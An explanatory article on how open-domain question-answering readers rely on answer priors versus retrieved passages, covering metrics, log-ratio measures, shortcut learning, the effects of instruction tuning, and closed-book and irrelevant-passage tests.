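# Answer priors and evidence use in open-domain question answering

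## Readers, passages and answer priors

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject without being given a document that contains the answer. The input is a question and the output is a short string, such as a name or a date. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) treat the source of evidence as the system designer's choice, not as part of the task. A system may search Wikipedia or a company's files, or a language model may answer closed-book, using what it learned in training, with no passages or search tools. Both approaches count as open-domain question answering, and a correct answer earns the same score under either.

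### From question to answer

Most systems search before they answer, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever first selects passages for the question from a large collection. Lee and colleagues, for example, split the English Wikipedia into more than 13 million blocks, each with over 2,000 stretches of text that could serve as an answer. A collection this large cannot be examined closely for every question, so retrievers rely on fast comparisons. BM25, an old and still common formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and ranks the passages by dot product.

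Some systems then add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that re-sorts the retrieved passages and keeps a few. For their analysis in *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, Shao and Huang (2021) built a system that retrieves 100 passages and keeps ten. The last component, the reader, receives the question and the remaining passages and produces the answer.

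Lee and colleagues write the score of a candidate answer as a sum:

S(b, s, q) = S_retr(b, q) + S_read(b, s, q)

Here q is the question, b is a passage and s is a span of text within it. The system returns the span with the highest total. Neither term directly measures whether the passage supports the answer, because the system's training raises both terms when the passage contains the correct string, even if the passage doesn't show that the answer is correct.

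Their reader is extractive, meaning that it copies its answer out of a passage. It represents each stretch of text by the vectors of its first and last tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores it. An extractive reader cannot return a string that no passage contains, but this is only a weak guarantee that it uses the evidence. With thousands of stretches to choose from, an answer that was likely even without the passages will often be somewhere in the input.

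A generative reader writes its answer token by token, and the answer need not occur in any passage, as the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) points out. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced an influential design of this kind, fusion-in-decoder. It uses a network with two halves: an encoder, which turns text into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the output while drawing on those vectors. The system joins the question to each passage and its title, and the encoder processes each of these bundles separately, with no access to the others. The system then lays the resulting vectors end to end, and the decoder attends to all of them at once as it writes. The formula in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*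 (2024) fits on one line:

a = D([E(p₁); …; E(pₙ)])

E is the encoder, D the decoder and pᵢ the i-th passage with the question attached. Because the encoder processes each passage separately, its computation grows in proportion to the number of passages rather than its square, so the reader can process 100 of them. Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 improved results by 6% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and by 3.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The encoder also receives no information about each passage's position in the list, so the order of the passages doesn't affect the answer.

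Systems today commonly place the passages in the prompt of a general language model, which processes the whole prompt as one sequence, so their order can matter. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), for example, uses a prompt with the question followed by numbered documents of at most about 400 words. The same model will also answer the question without documents, which makes it easy to compare its answers with and without them.

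### Exact match and F1

The two usual scores come from *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced the reading-comprehension dataset of that name. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the reader's answer equals a gold answer, one that the dataset's annotators marked as correct. Before comparing answers, the scoring script typically lowercases them and strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces.

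F1 gives partial credit. It treats the two strings as bags of tokens and takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reader's tokens that occur in the gold answer) and recall (the share of the gold answer's tokens that occur in the reader's). Suppose the gold answer is "monsoon trough" and the reader produces "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Once the article drops out, two of the reader's four tokens match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Where a question has several gold answers, the best F1 counts. (In work on questions with several valid answers, F1 usually means the overlap between two sets of answers instead.)

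Exact match and F1 both penalize correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. People reached only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on SQuAD, mostly because of inessential extra words like those above. Language models lose more because they phrase answers more freely. On Natural Questions, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) puts GPT-4 at 61.8% by string matching and 80.3% by human judgement, while a fusion-in-decoder reader goes from 59.2% to 69.7%. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise attributes most exact-match failures to differences in form, based on a manual check.

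Better judges of wording fix that problem, but the passages still don't affect the score. Exact match, F1 and a human marker who sees only the answer all compare the system's answer with a reference answer.

### The answer prior and the log ratio

To find out whether the passages changed anything, one has to look at probabilities. Write p(a|q) for the probability that a reader gives answer a from the question q alone. This is the answer prior. Write p(a|q,D) for the probability of the same answer once the reader has also received the passages D. The effect of the passages on that answer is the log ratio:

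log [p(a|q,D) / p(a|q)] = log p(a|q,D) − log p(a|q)

A value of zero means the passages did not change the answer's probability. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means they doubled it.

*Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues, 2026) treats this quantity as the pointwise mutual information between answer and passages, and *LLM Microscope* (2025) calls it "contextual log-likelihood gain". To compute it, one feeds the model a fixed answer and adds up the log-probability of each token given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. One then repeats this with the passages in the input and subtracts the first sum from the second. Both papers do this for the correct answer, but to diagnose a reader, it makes sense to do it for the answer the reader gave as well. The answer's wording matters because a model may split its probability between "New York" and "New York City",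 and a calculation on one form will miss the passages' effect on the other.

Here is an invented example with two candidate answers, A and B.

| Answer | Probability without passages | Probability with passages | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| All others | 0.35 | 0.04 | −2.17 |

The reader outputs A with or without the passages, so a record of its outputs shows no change. But the passages multiplied the probability of B by six and that of A by only 1.1, which raised B's probability relative to A's by a factor of about 5.5. Because A started out 12 times as likely as B, that factor would have had to exceed 12 for B to overtake A.

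A model that keeps its prior answer despite a contrary passage is not necessarily wrong. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a model that, according to a shocking new census, Tagalog is the most commonly spoken language in Austria, and then asks for the country's official language. The model could reasonably still answer German. The only problem is that the output alone does not show how the passages affected the answer.

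Nguyen and colleagues also found real cases like the one in the table. They put a false statement before each of 500 questions about official languages (for example, that Brazil's is French) and ran them through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In some cases the statement moved a lot of probability to the false answer without making it the model's top answer.

### What makes an answer likely without support

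A reader already finds some answers more likely than others before it receives any passage. The most familiar source of this prior is parametric memory, the facts that training stored in the model's weights. Even in 2020, large models could answer many questions from memory alone. Izacard and Grave list a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters at 36.6% exact match on Natural Questions, against 44.1% for their own reader, which had 770 million parameters and passages from BM25. On TriviaQA's hidden test set, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with no passages, and the best fusion-in-decoder reader scored 80.1%. Retrieval brings large gains, as Izacard and Grave conclude, but these figures also show that a big enough model could reach most of these scores without any passage.

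Answer priors can also come from regularities in the dataset, which a reader can use without knowing the fact in question. "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?" calls for a whole number, probably a small one, so a reader with no information about Alabama can still put a fair amount of probability on "seven". Some answers are also more frequent than others. Lee and colleagues observe that people who write a question with the answer already in mind, as for TriviaQA and SQuAD, often leave hints in it. Shao and Huang deliberately use such clues. The first stage of their system proposes candidates from single passages that may not hold strong evidence, and the answer type and similar hints are enough for even a weak model to list most of the right answers, along with many wrong ones. Training rewards such guesses whenever they match the gold answer.

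Memory and dataset regularities both contribute to p(a|q), and its value alone is not enough to tell them apart. A prior of 0.60 may arise because the training text stated the fact a thousand times, or because the answer is popular and of the right type.

Surface cues in the passages, such as how often or where an answer occurs, have no effect until D is in the input. They therefore show up in the log ratio, where they are indistinguishable from evidence.

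Repetition is the awkward case, because it is partly a legitimate signal. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence Aggregation for Answer Re-Ranking in Open-Domain Question Answering*, noticed that correct answers tend to turn up in more passages than incorrect ones, and they built a reranker that does little more than count. Counting makes sense when the passages are independent of one another. Naphade tested what happens when they are not, using yes/no questions on contested topics and documents that all opposed the model's initial answer. Several different documents changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1-8B in 67.6% of cases. Paraphrases of a single document changed it in 76.5%, and the other three models in the test showed the same pattern. (With only one or two documents, at least for the Llama model whose curve Naphade discusses, different documents did better. The paraphrases pulled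 ahead as they piled up.)

Exact copies may matter less. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which duplicating a retrieved item word for word left overall correctness unchanged. Perhaps the questions explain the difference, since a model is closer to changing its answer when a yes/no question is contested. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), prompts telling models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the bias towards repeated claims, but removed it only in the largest Llama model.

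The position of the useful document in the prompt affects recent models less than it affected older ones. Older work with GPT-3.5 found drops of more than 20 points when the useful document sat in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed one useful document at five different positions among 20 and measured the gap in exact match between the best position and the worst. Averaged over four languages, the gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Model size did not fully explain the gap, since the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 had the same 4.1-point gap as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek models' results became more even across positions when the models reasoned at length before answering. The other 19 documents were random, whereas real retrievers also return misleading passages that look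 relevant. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for over 60% of queries. A bad position then reduces the influence of misleading passages as well as useful ones, and arranging passages to suit the model worked no better than shuffling them.

The crudest cue is that an answer appears in the prompt at all. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of" and put other text in front. The single word "Asia" shifted Llama 3.1 8B towards the wrong continent. Even random words became more probable after appearing in the prompt. Such words typically start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and a mention can multiply that by 10 to 100, which is a log ratio of 2.3 to 4.6. *Sentence-Level Contextual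 Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) derives how these gains add up over the tokens of a longer string. Answer B in the table had a log ratio of 1.79. The comparison is loose, because B started at 0.05 and had less room to grow, and Niu and colleagues tested only GPT-2 XL and Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters. Still, a large log ratio for an answer that started out very unlikely is poor evidence that the reader weighed what the passage said.

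### Containing an answer and supporting it

A passage contains an answer if the answer's text occurs in it, and supports the answer if its content shows that the answer is right. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question of who developed the XY coordinate plane. A passage on René Descartes's invention of Cartesian coordinates supports the gold answer, while a passage that gives his birthplace as La Haye en Touraine contains the answer without supporting it. For the Alabama question, a sentence on the state's seven congressional districts supports "seven", but a sentence that calls Alabama one of seven states with a certain tax on food does not.

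Passages can also support an answer only partially. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question asking which physicist, mathematician and astronomer discovered the first four moons of Jupiter. Many passages match half the question by describing Isaac Newton as a physicist, mathematician and astronomer, but only Galileo has passages that support both halves.

Researchers often use string matching to judge whether a passage supports an answer because it is easy, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a passage may include the answer string without the relation that the question asks about, while another may support the answer through a paraphrase or an alias and never use the string. In a hand check of 20 questions for *Evidentiality-guided Generation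 for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021), the passages with the answer string gave no evidence for the answer in 30% of cases. Terminology adds to the confusion, since Shao and Huang call any passages that cover an answer "supporting passages", though they say in a footnote that they are stretching the term.

### Correct answers that owe nothing to the passages

Suppose the retriever returns only the passage about Descartes's birthplace, and the reader answers "René Descartes", for an exact match score of 1. The name may have come from memory, or it may have been the only plausible person in the input. If the retriever had returned the passage about Cartesian coordinates instead, the answer and score would be the same. We cannot distinguish these cases by accuracy, because a strong prior on the right answer produces that answer regardless of what the passages contain.

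Relying on the prior is harmless in a quiz, but not when the model's memory is out of date. If an organisation's director changed after the model's training ended, a reader that relies on its prior gives the old director's name even when the passages name the new one. A test set with answers from the same years as the training text will not expose this error, because memory and passages agree. Chang and colleagues list timely updates, private data and specialised domains as the uses for which retrieval is most valuable. The prior is likely to be wrong or empty in these uses, so a high score on well-known public facts is little guide to how well a reader will handle them.

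Even when an answer is right, a user may be unable to check it against the passage supplied with it. If the answer is "René Descartes" and the user finds only a sentence about a town in Touraine, the user can't confirm the answer from the passage and has to trust the model.

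## Why readers learn to answer without the evidence

Training adjusts a reader's weights to lower a number called the loss, and the usual loss depends only on how much probability the reader gives the gold answer. For a question q, passages D and gold answer a, it is

loss = −log p(a|q,D)

A generative reader adds this up token by token, and an extractive reader applies it to the answer's position in the text. In both cases it equals the loss from the question alone minus the log ratio:

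−log p(a|q,D) = −log p(a|q) − log [p(a|q,D) / p(a|q)]

A reader can lower its loss by giving the right answer a higher probability before it sees the passages or by using the passages to raise that probability, and training rewards both equally. Surface cues in the passages lower the loss just as evidence does. The prior also limits how much the passages can help. If the gold answer has a prior of 0.9, the loss from the question alone is about 0.1 (with natural logarithms), and perfect use of the passages could reduce it by no more than that. With a prior of 0.05, the passages could reduce the loss by up to 3.0.

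An example also changes the weights less when the reader already gives its answer a high probability. Readers usually turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, and the gradient on the gold answer's score then has size 1 − p(a|q,D). That is 0.90 when the answer's probability is 0.10, and 0.05 when it is 0.95. Once some cue has raised the probability to 0.95, the reader learns little more from the example, including how to read the passage that supports the answer.

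### Distant supervision

Most question-answering datasets list questions and answers but not the passages that support them. Developers therefore often train retrievers and extractive readers with distant supervision, which treats every passage that contains the answer as a positive example.

The hand check mentioned earlier, which found no real evidence in 30% of cases, comes from *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi. They looked only at the top three passages from a dense retriever, where one would expect the best evidence. The sample was only 20 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

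One of their examples asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the gold answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. Only one of the three passages contains his full name. It mentions that his work had been published, then describes how John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups. A reader that followed this passage would answer "Newlands", and the loss would penalise it. Another question asks who plays Skyler in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*. All three passages list Paris Berelc among the cast, but none connects her with Skyler, so training rewards the reader for picking the right name from a list of actors.

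A fusion-in-decoder reader trains only on the final answer, without passage labels, so nothing in its training distinguishes passages that contain evidence from those that don't. Asai and colleagues examined 50 of such a reader's errors on Natural Questions and put 23 down to faulty annotations. In many of the other cases, the retriever had found the right evidence but the reader failed to use it. For example, when asked for the air date of the second season of *Hyori's Bed and Breakfast*, the reader attended most to a passage about the second season of *Queen Sugar*. Of all the reader's wrong answers, more than 5% appeared in none of the retrieved passages, compared with 0.5% of its correct answers. Asai and colleagues attribute this to answers memorised in training.

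They then tried to make better labels by removing one passage at a time from a trained reader's input. If the reader stopped answering correctly only when a certain passage was missing, that passage counted as evidence. They trained a labelling model on these passages and on ones marked by human annotators, and about 95% of its labels were correct in a manual check. Training a reader to predict these labels as well as the answer raised exact match on Natural Questions from 46.9% to 47.9%. With labels from string matching, it reached 47.3%. A developer who looks only at exact match would therefore see little reason to give up string matching, even though many of its labels are wrong.

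### Shortcuts in reading comprehension

Researchers had already studied this problem in reading comprehension, where the reader receives a single passage that contains the answer. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of the question "When did the Scholastic journal come out?", paired with a passage saying that the magazine was begun as a one-page journal in September 1876. A person would connect "come out" with "begun", but a model can return the only date in the passage.

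To see how such questions affect training, they built 7,072 pairs of examples from SQuAD. Both examples in a pair ask the same question, reworded to share few words with the passage. In the hard version, the passage has several candidates of the right type, such as Beyoncé and Lisa for a "who" question. The easy version omits the sentences with the wrong candidates. They trained BiDAF, a small reader from 2017, on mixtures with 0% to 90% easy versions. As the share of easy versions grew, its F1 fell from 69% to 55% on hard test questions but stayed fairly steady on easy ones. BERT, an early pretrained model, also got worse on hard questions.

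One test passage states that Luther entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. After training on hard versions alone, BiDAF answered 1506 to the question of when he graduated. When more than 70% of the training questions were easy, it learned only that "when" calls for a date. Lai and colleagues also found that models learn the easy versions earlier, and they argue that this keeps models from developing harder skills later. Part of the drop may simply come from having fewer hard questions to learn from, since only about 630 remain when 90% are easy.

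In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on only the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage. On the ordinary development set it scored 37.5% F1, against 85.1% for BERT trained on a random sample of the same size. It scored 85.8% when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1% when it was anywhere else. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages raised the overall score to 81.9%. The shuffling didn't change the questions or answers, so the position of the answers must have caused the failure.

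Ko and colleagues could also prevent the failure by adding a term to the model's scores during training for how often answers occur at each sentence position, then dropping it at test time. Because the term already accounted for position, learning it helped the model less during training. F1 rose to 81.6% when the term's weight was learned, but reached only 42.2% when the weight was fixed. These results come from an extreme training set. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, where about a third of answers are in the first sentence, did equally well on both groups of questions.

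Some shortcuts are easier to learn than others. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three of them:

- Position: take the answer from the first sentence.
- Word matching: take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: return the only name or date of the right type.

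They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining, on questions that all three shortcuts solve, then tested the models on questions that only one shortcut or none solves. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models did best when only the position shortcut worked. The models also did somewhat better when only word matching or only type matching worked than when no shortcut did, so they had learned a mixture of the three.

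Shinoda and colleagues also measured how hard each shortcut is to learn. For each one, they trained a model on a growing share of a dataset in which only that shortcut works. At each step, the model predicted the next batch of answers, and they added up the bits needed to correct its predictions. Fewer bits mean the shortcut is easier to learn.

| Shortcut | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
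|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The figures are in thousands of bits. The position shortcut is the easiest to learn in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD, and by a wide margin on Natural Questions. The shortcuts that are easiest to learn were also the easiest to prevent, because they needed a smaller share of counterexamples in the training set. Changing that share was not enough to prevent the harder ones.

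These were small extractive models, each trained on a single dataset. A large language model has another cue, its parametric memory, which works for many questions.

### Context-parametric inversion

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that tuning at first makes the model rely more on the text it receives, but that this increase does not continue. One would expect it to continue, because some instructions come with a text to work from.

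The experiments used Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, each tuned on the public instruction datasets TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca for up to two passes through the data. Every 50 steps, the model was tested on inputs that contradict its memory. One passage describes an earthquake in 2030 that destroys most of Kabul, after which the Afghan government moves to Herat. The model is then asked for the capital of Afghanistan, and the answer "Herat" counts as relying on the passage. The tests consisted of 400 questions about invented events like this one, altered biographies of 500 real people, and instructions to give a famous quotation the wrong ending ("Absence makes the heart grow heavy").

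As Llama2-7B trained on TULU, its context reliance on these conflict tests rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. On the invented events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. One of these, SQuAD, does require a passage, but its passages agree with the facts, so a model that comes to rely more on memory loses little there. Context reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause of the decline.

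Goyal and colleagues tested several other explanations, mostly with Llama2-7B and Alpaca. To check whether the model was learning new facts that competed with the test passages, they removed the 5% of examples that named countries or their capitals, but reliance on false passages about capitals still fell. To check whether too few examples came with a text, they trained only on those that did, about 30% of Alpaca, and reliance fell again. It also fell when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer. Telling the model at test time to answer only from the input did not prevent the drop either.

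What did work was to remove the 25% of examples whose responses the model found most predictable without the text, in other words those with the highest answer prior. Context reliance then barely dropped on Alpaca and did not drop at all on SQuAD. (Benchmark scores were lower than with all of Alpaca.)

To explain this, they analyse a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, as in [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. In simplified notation, its scores for the possible answers are

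scores = σ_c v(c) + σ_s v(s) + σ_r v(r)

Here v(c) is the set of scores that the context token c contributes, and σ_c is the model's attention to that token. The terms for s and r are defined the same way. Suppose training can change only the attention. The training set contains "context-critical" examples, in which the model does not know the fact and only c points to the answer. It also contains examples of facts the model memorised in pretraining, for which s points to the answer more strongly than c does.

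1. At the start, the context-critical examples have a high loss and therefore large gradients. They are also at least as numerous as the known facts. They shift attention from s to c.
2. After this step the model answers them well, and their gradients shrink.
3. The known facts now supply most of the gradient. Since s predicts their answers better than c, they shift attention back to s.

When c and s disagree at test time, the probability of the context's answer therefore rises after the first step and falls after the second. Pure recall examples, which have no context, push the model further towards s. If training can also change the v terms, the model starts to memorise the facts in the context-critical examples, and these facts gradually become known too.

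The proof covers two gradient steps in a toy model with a suitably chosen learning rate, so the filtering experiment is better evidence that something similar happens in a model with 7 billion parameters. Llama2-7B's attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning, but Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about this.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, instead point to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. They found that tuned models became worse at using a text from the user when the template was in place. They trace this to training examples whose responses hardly depend on what the user wrote, which teach the model to give less weight to the user's turn. Examples that do depend on the user's text were rare in all three instruction datasets they checked.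 The two explanations could both be true, and both attribute the problem to examples that a model can answer without the text.

### Tuning with and without passages

If such examples cause the problem, tuning on examples with relevant passages should help. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, one with relevant passages added to the training examples and one without. They then tested both versions with passages on 11 question-answering datasets. Tuning with passages raised the average score by 5.5 points, with gains of 8.6 points on the two datasets designed to expose failures to use the passages and 4.8 on the rest. But Llama 2's score fell from 69.8% to 60.2% on T-REx, a set of questions about simple facts.

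Internal measurements of Llama 3.1 fit these results. The version tuned with passages gave its highest attention to the passage for 60.6% of the tokens in its answers, compared with 23.6% for the other version. But the version tuned with passages did worse in closed-book tests.

A change to the training loss helps explain the trade-off. Lee, Yoon and colleagues normally computed the loss on the response alone. When they also included the passage text, training the model to predict it, Llama 3.1's average score fell from 61.5% to 55.9%, below the 57.7% of the version tuned without passages. A model seems to learn to look facts up when they are provided and it is not trained to reproduce them.

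This result is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' finding that context reliance fell even when every training example came with a text. Tuning with passages can leave a model more reliant on them than tuning without, even if its reliance has already peaked. Lee, Yoon and colleagues compare two finished models, so their figures do not show whether either one relied on passages more earlier in training. The advantage of tuning with passages narrowed as the number of retrieved passages grew towards 20, perhaps because a model that relies on its input is more easily misled by irrelevant passages.

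Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found the same trade-off in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tuned the models on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents. Zero, four or eight of these were from the right field, so only the relevance of the text varied while the amount stayed about the same. Models trained with more documents from the right field did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer.

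Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that a longer input never raises the minimum amount of information about the task that a model's weights must hold to reach a given error rate, because the model could always ignore the extra text and do what it would with the shorter input. The proof shows only that a model can reach the same error rate with less information in its weights, while the experiments suggest that it does.

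### From training runs to released models

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the training data themselves. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, instead compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models as their developers released them. The prompts contained false facts, either as a single sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a short passage with supporting detail. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model followed the false text.

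| Model | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much more likely to reject a false sentence presented on its own, which Pandere and colleagues regard as the right response to an unsupported claim. It had far less effect on how the models responded to passages, which are closer to what a retriever returns. Goyal and colleagues did see reliance on full passages decline, but they placed the answers at varied points in the text, whereas the Messi passage repeats the false fact and ends with it. Whether a tuned model appears to ignore its input can therefore depend on how the test presents the false fact.

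Comparing released versions of a model shows how much each relies on context after training, but not whether that reliance was higher partway through or which examples lowered it. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their tuning data, and many also use reinforcement learning, whose effect none of these experiments isolates. So although the experiments show that training can shift a model towards its memory or towards its input, users cannot infer from them which way training shifted a particular deployed reader.

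## Testing a reader with the evidence taken away

The most direct way to find out whether a reader needed its passages is to take them away and ask the question again. From cheapest to most expensive, a tester can:

1. give the reader no passages at all;
2. give it irrelevant passages;
3. remove only the supporting passages;
4. remove an equal amount of text that supports nothing, as a control for support removal.

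The closed-book and irrelevant-passage tests require only the questions and gold answers. The support-removal test and its control also require labels showing which passages support each answer.

### Closed-book answering

Suppose a reader answers 70% of questions correctly with passages and 50% without. At most 50% of questions can have been answered correctly both times, so at least 20% were answered correctly only with the passages. That share could be as high as 50% if the passages also turned right answers into wrong ones on 30% of questions. The exact share can't be calculated from the two averages, so it is worth recording both results for every question.

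When a reader answers correctly both with and without the passages, the closed-book result shows that the prior could have produced the answer. The reader may still have taken it from the passages, just as someone who knows the capital of France can still read it off a map. The log ratio is slightly more informative here because it shows whether the passages raised the answer's probability at all.

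A wrong closed-book answer also doesn't establish that the model lacks the fact. The model may know it but decline to answer, or word the answer in a way that the scoring script rejects. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, sort questions by whether a model answers them correctly without documents, but they warn that this records how the model behaved rather than what it stably knows. Repeating the test with a reworded prompt would show how many questions move between the two groups when only the wording changes.

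Closed-book scores vary widely between datasets. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports low scores on SQuAD and on a version of Natural Questions, but scores between 73.0% and 92.8% on CounterFact, a set of simple facts that researchers often use to create conflicts between passages and memory. On questions about long documents in *MGAL* (2026), the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 0.73 to 0.31 when they answered without the document, so they could have earned up to two fifths of their original score without reading it.

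### Question-only and passage-only baselines

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, complained that papers introducing reading-comprehension datasets often did not report how well a model could do while ignoring the question or the passage. They therefore trained readers on altered versions of five popular datasets. For the question-only version, they replaced the passage with gibberish and scattered the candidate answers through it. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage with its answer but attached a random question.

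| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and gives the reader the 20 preceding sentences as context. When the missing word was a verb, the reader did slightly better without that context. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, readers given only the passage scored at least 50% on 14 tasks. On one task, a reader given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% when given both the question and the passage.

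In both Who-did-What and CNN, the reader must fill in a name missing from a sentence about a news story. CNN replaces all names with arbitrary markers, but Who-did-What leaves them in, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their readers memorised facts about particular people. Chance also explains some of the difference, since Who-did-What has an average of 3.5 candidates per question and a CNN passage contains about 26.

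SQuAD's 4.0% looks excellent in this table, and it shows that dataset regularities don't reveal the answers to its questions. It doesn't measure how many of those questions a large language model can answer from memory, because the reader was a small extractive model that had little knowledge of its own and had to find its answer among random words.

A question-only baseline, which trains a new model on questions alone, measures how much a dataset lets *some* model guess. A closed-book test instead withholds the passages from a finished reader to measure what that reader can guess, which is more useful for deciding whether to trust it.

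### Choosing questions and models with a low prior

Closed-book results can also help in designing an evaluation. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, first ran three models on all 1,604 questions without the case files, then dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models got right. This removes the most guessable questions, but a newer model may know answers that none of the three knew.

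Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, took the same precaution with the model that writes the answers. In their system, one model splits a question into smaller ones, others search for the answers, and a fixed model writes the final answer from their reports. They wanted differences in the final score to reflect the search. Without retrieval, DeepSeek scored 36.65% exact match on their 3,869 questions and Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%, so they chose Qwen3-32B to write the final answers. They had already excluded 256 questions that the first model answered without searching, 182 of them from PopQA, a set of simple questions about named entities.

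A low closed-book score makes it less likely that memory is hiding bad retrieval, but does not rule it out. The best system in the study scored 42.54%, so memory could in principle account for more than two fifths of its right answers. Cai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's high score to test data leaking into its training. General knowledge would also raise the score. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that broad pretraining can cover the facts a benchmark asks for, and that the usual checks for leaked test data cannot detect this.

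### Irrelevant passages

A closed-book prompt is shorter than the usual one and often has different instructions, either of which could change the answer. Replacing the real passages with irrelevant ones keeps the format the same. If the reader still gives the right answer, it did not need the evidence, but a wrong answer has more possible explanations.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a test of a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, some of them repeated, for 147 runs per condition. The model was right in 83.7% of runs closed-book, 77.6% with ordinary retrieved passages, and 0% with irrelevant ones. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages and to say so if they gave it too little information, and with irrelevant passages it said so every time. The 0% therefore mostly measures obedience to the prompt, not what the model knows. Testers can distinguish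 the two by counting refusals separately from wrong answers and by rerunning the test with a prompt that allows the model to use its own knowledge.

The type of irrelevant passage also affects how often a reader fails. Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, started with questions that a fusion-in-decoder reader answered correctly from one gold passage, then added up to four other passages. Random passages changed between 0.75% and 2.0% of the answers, while passages that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer changed between 8.3% and 15.9%. A reader given such lookalike passages may therefore fail because they mislead it, even if its prior would have been enough. Random passages are better for measuring the prior, though lookalikes are better for simulating a failed search.

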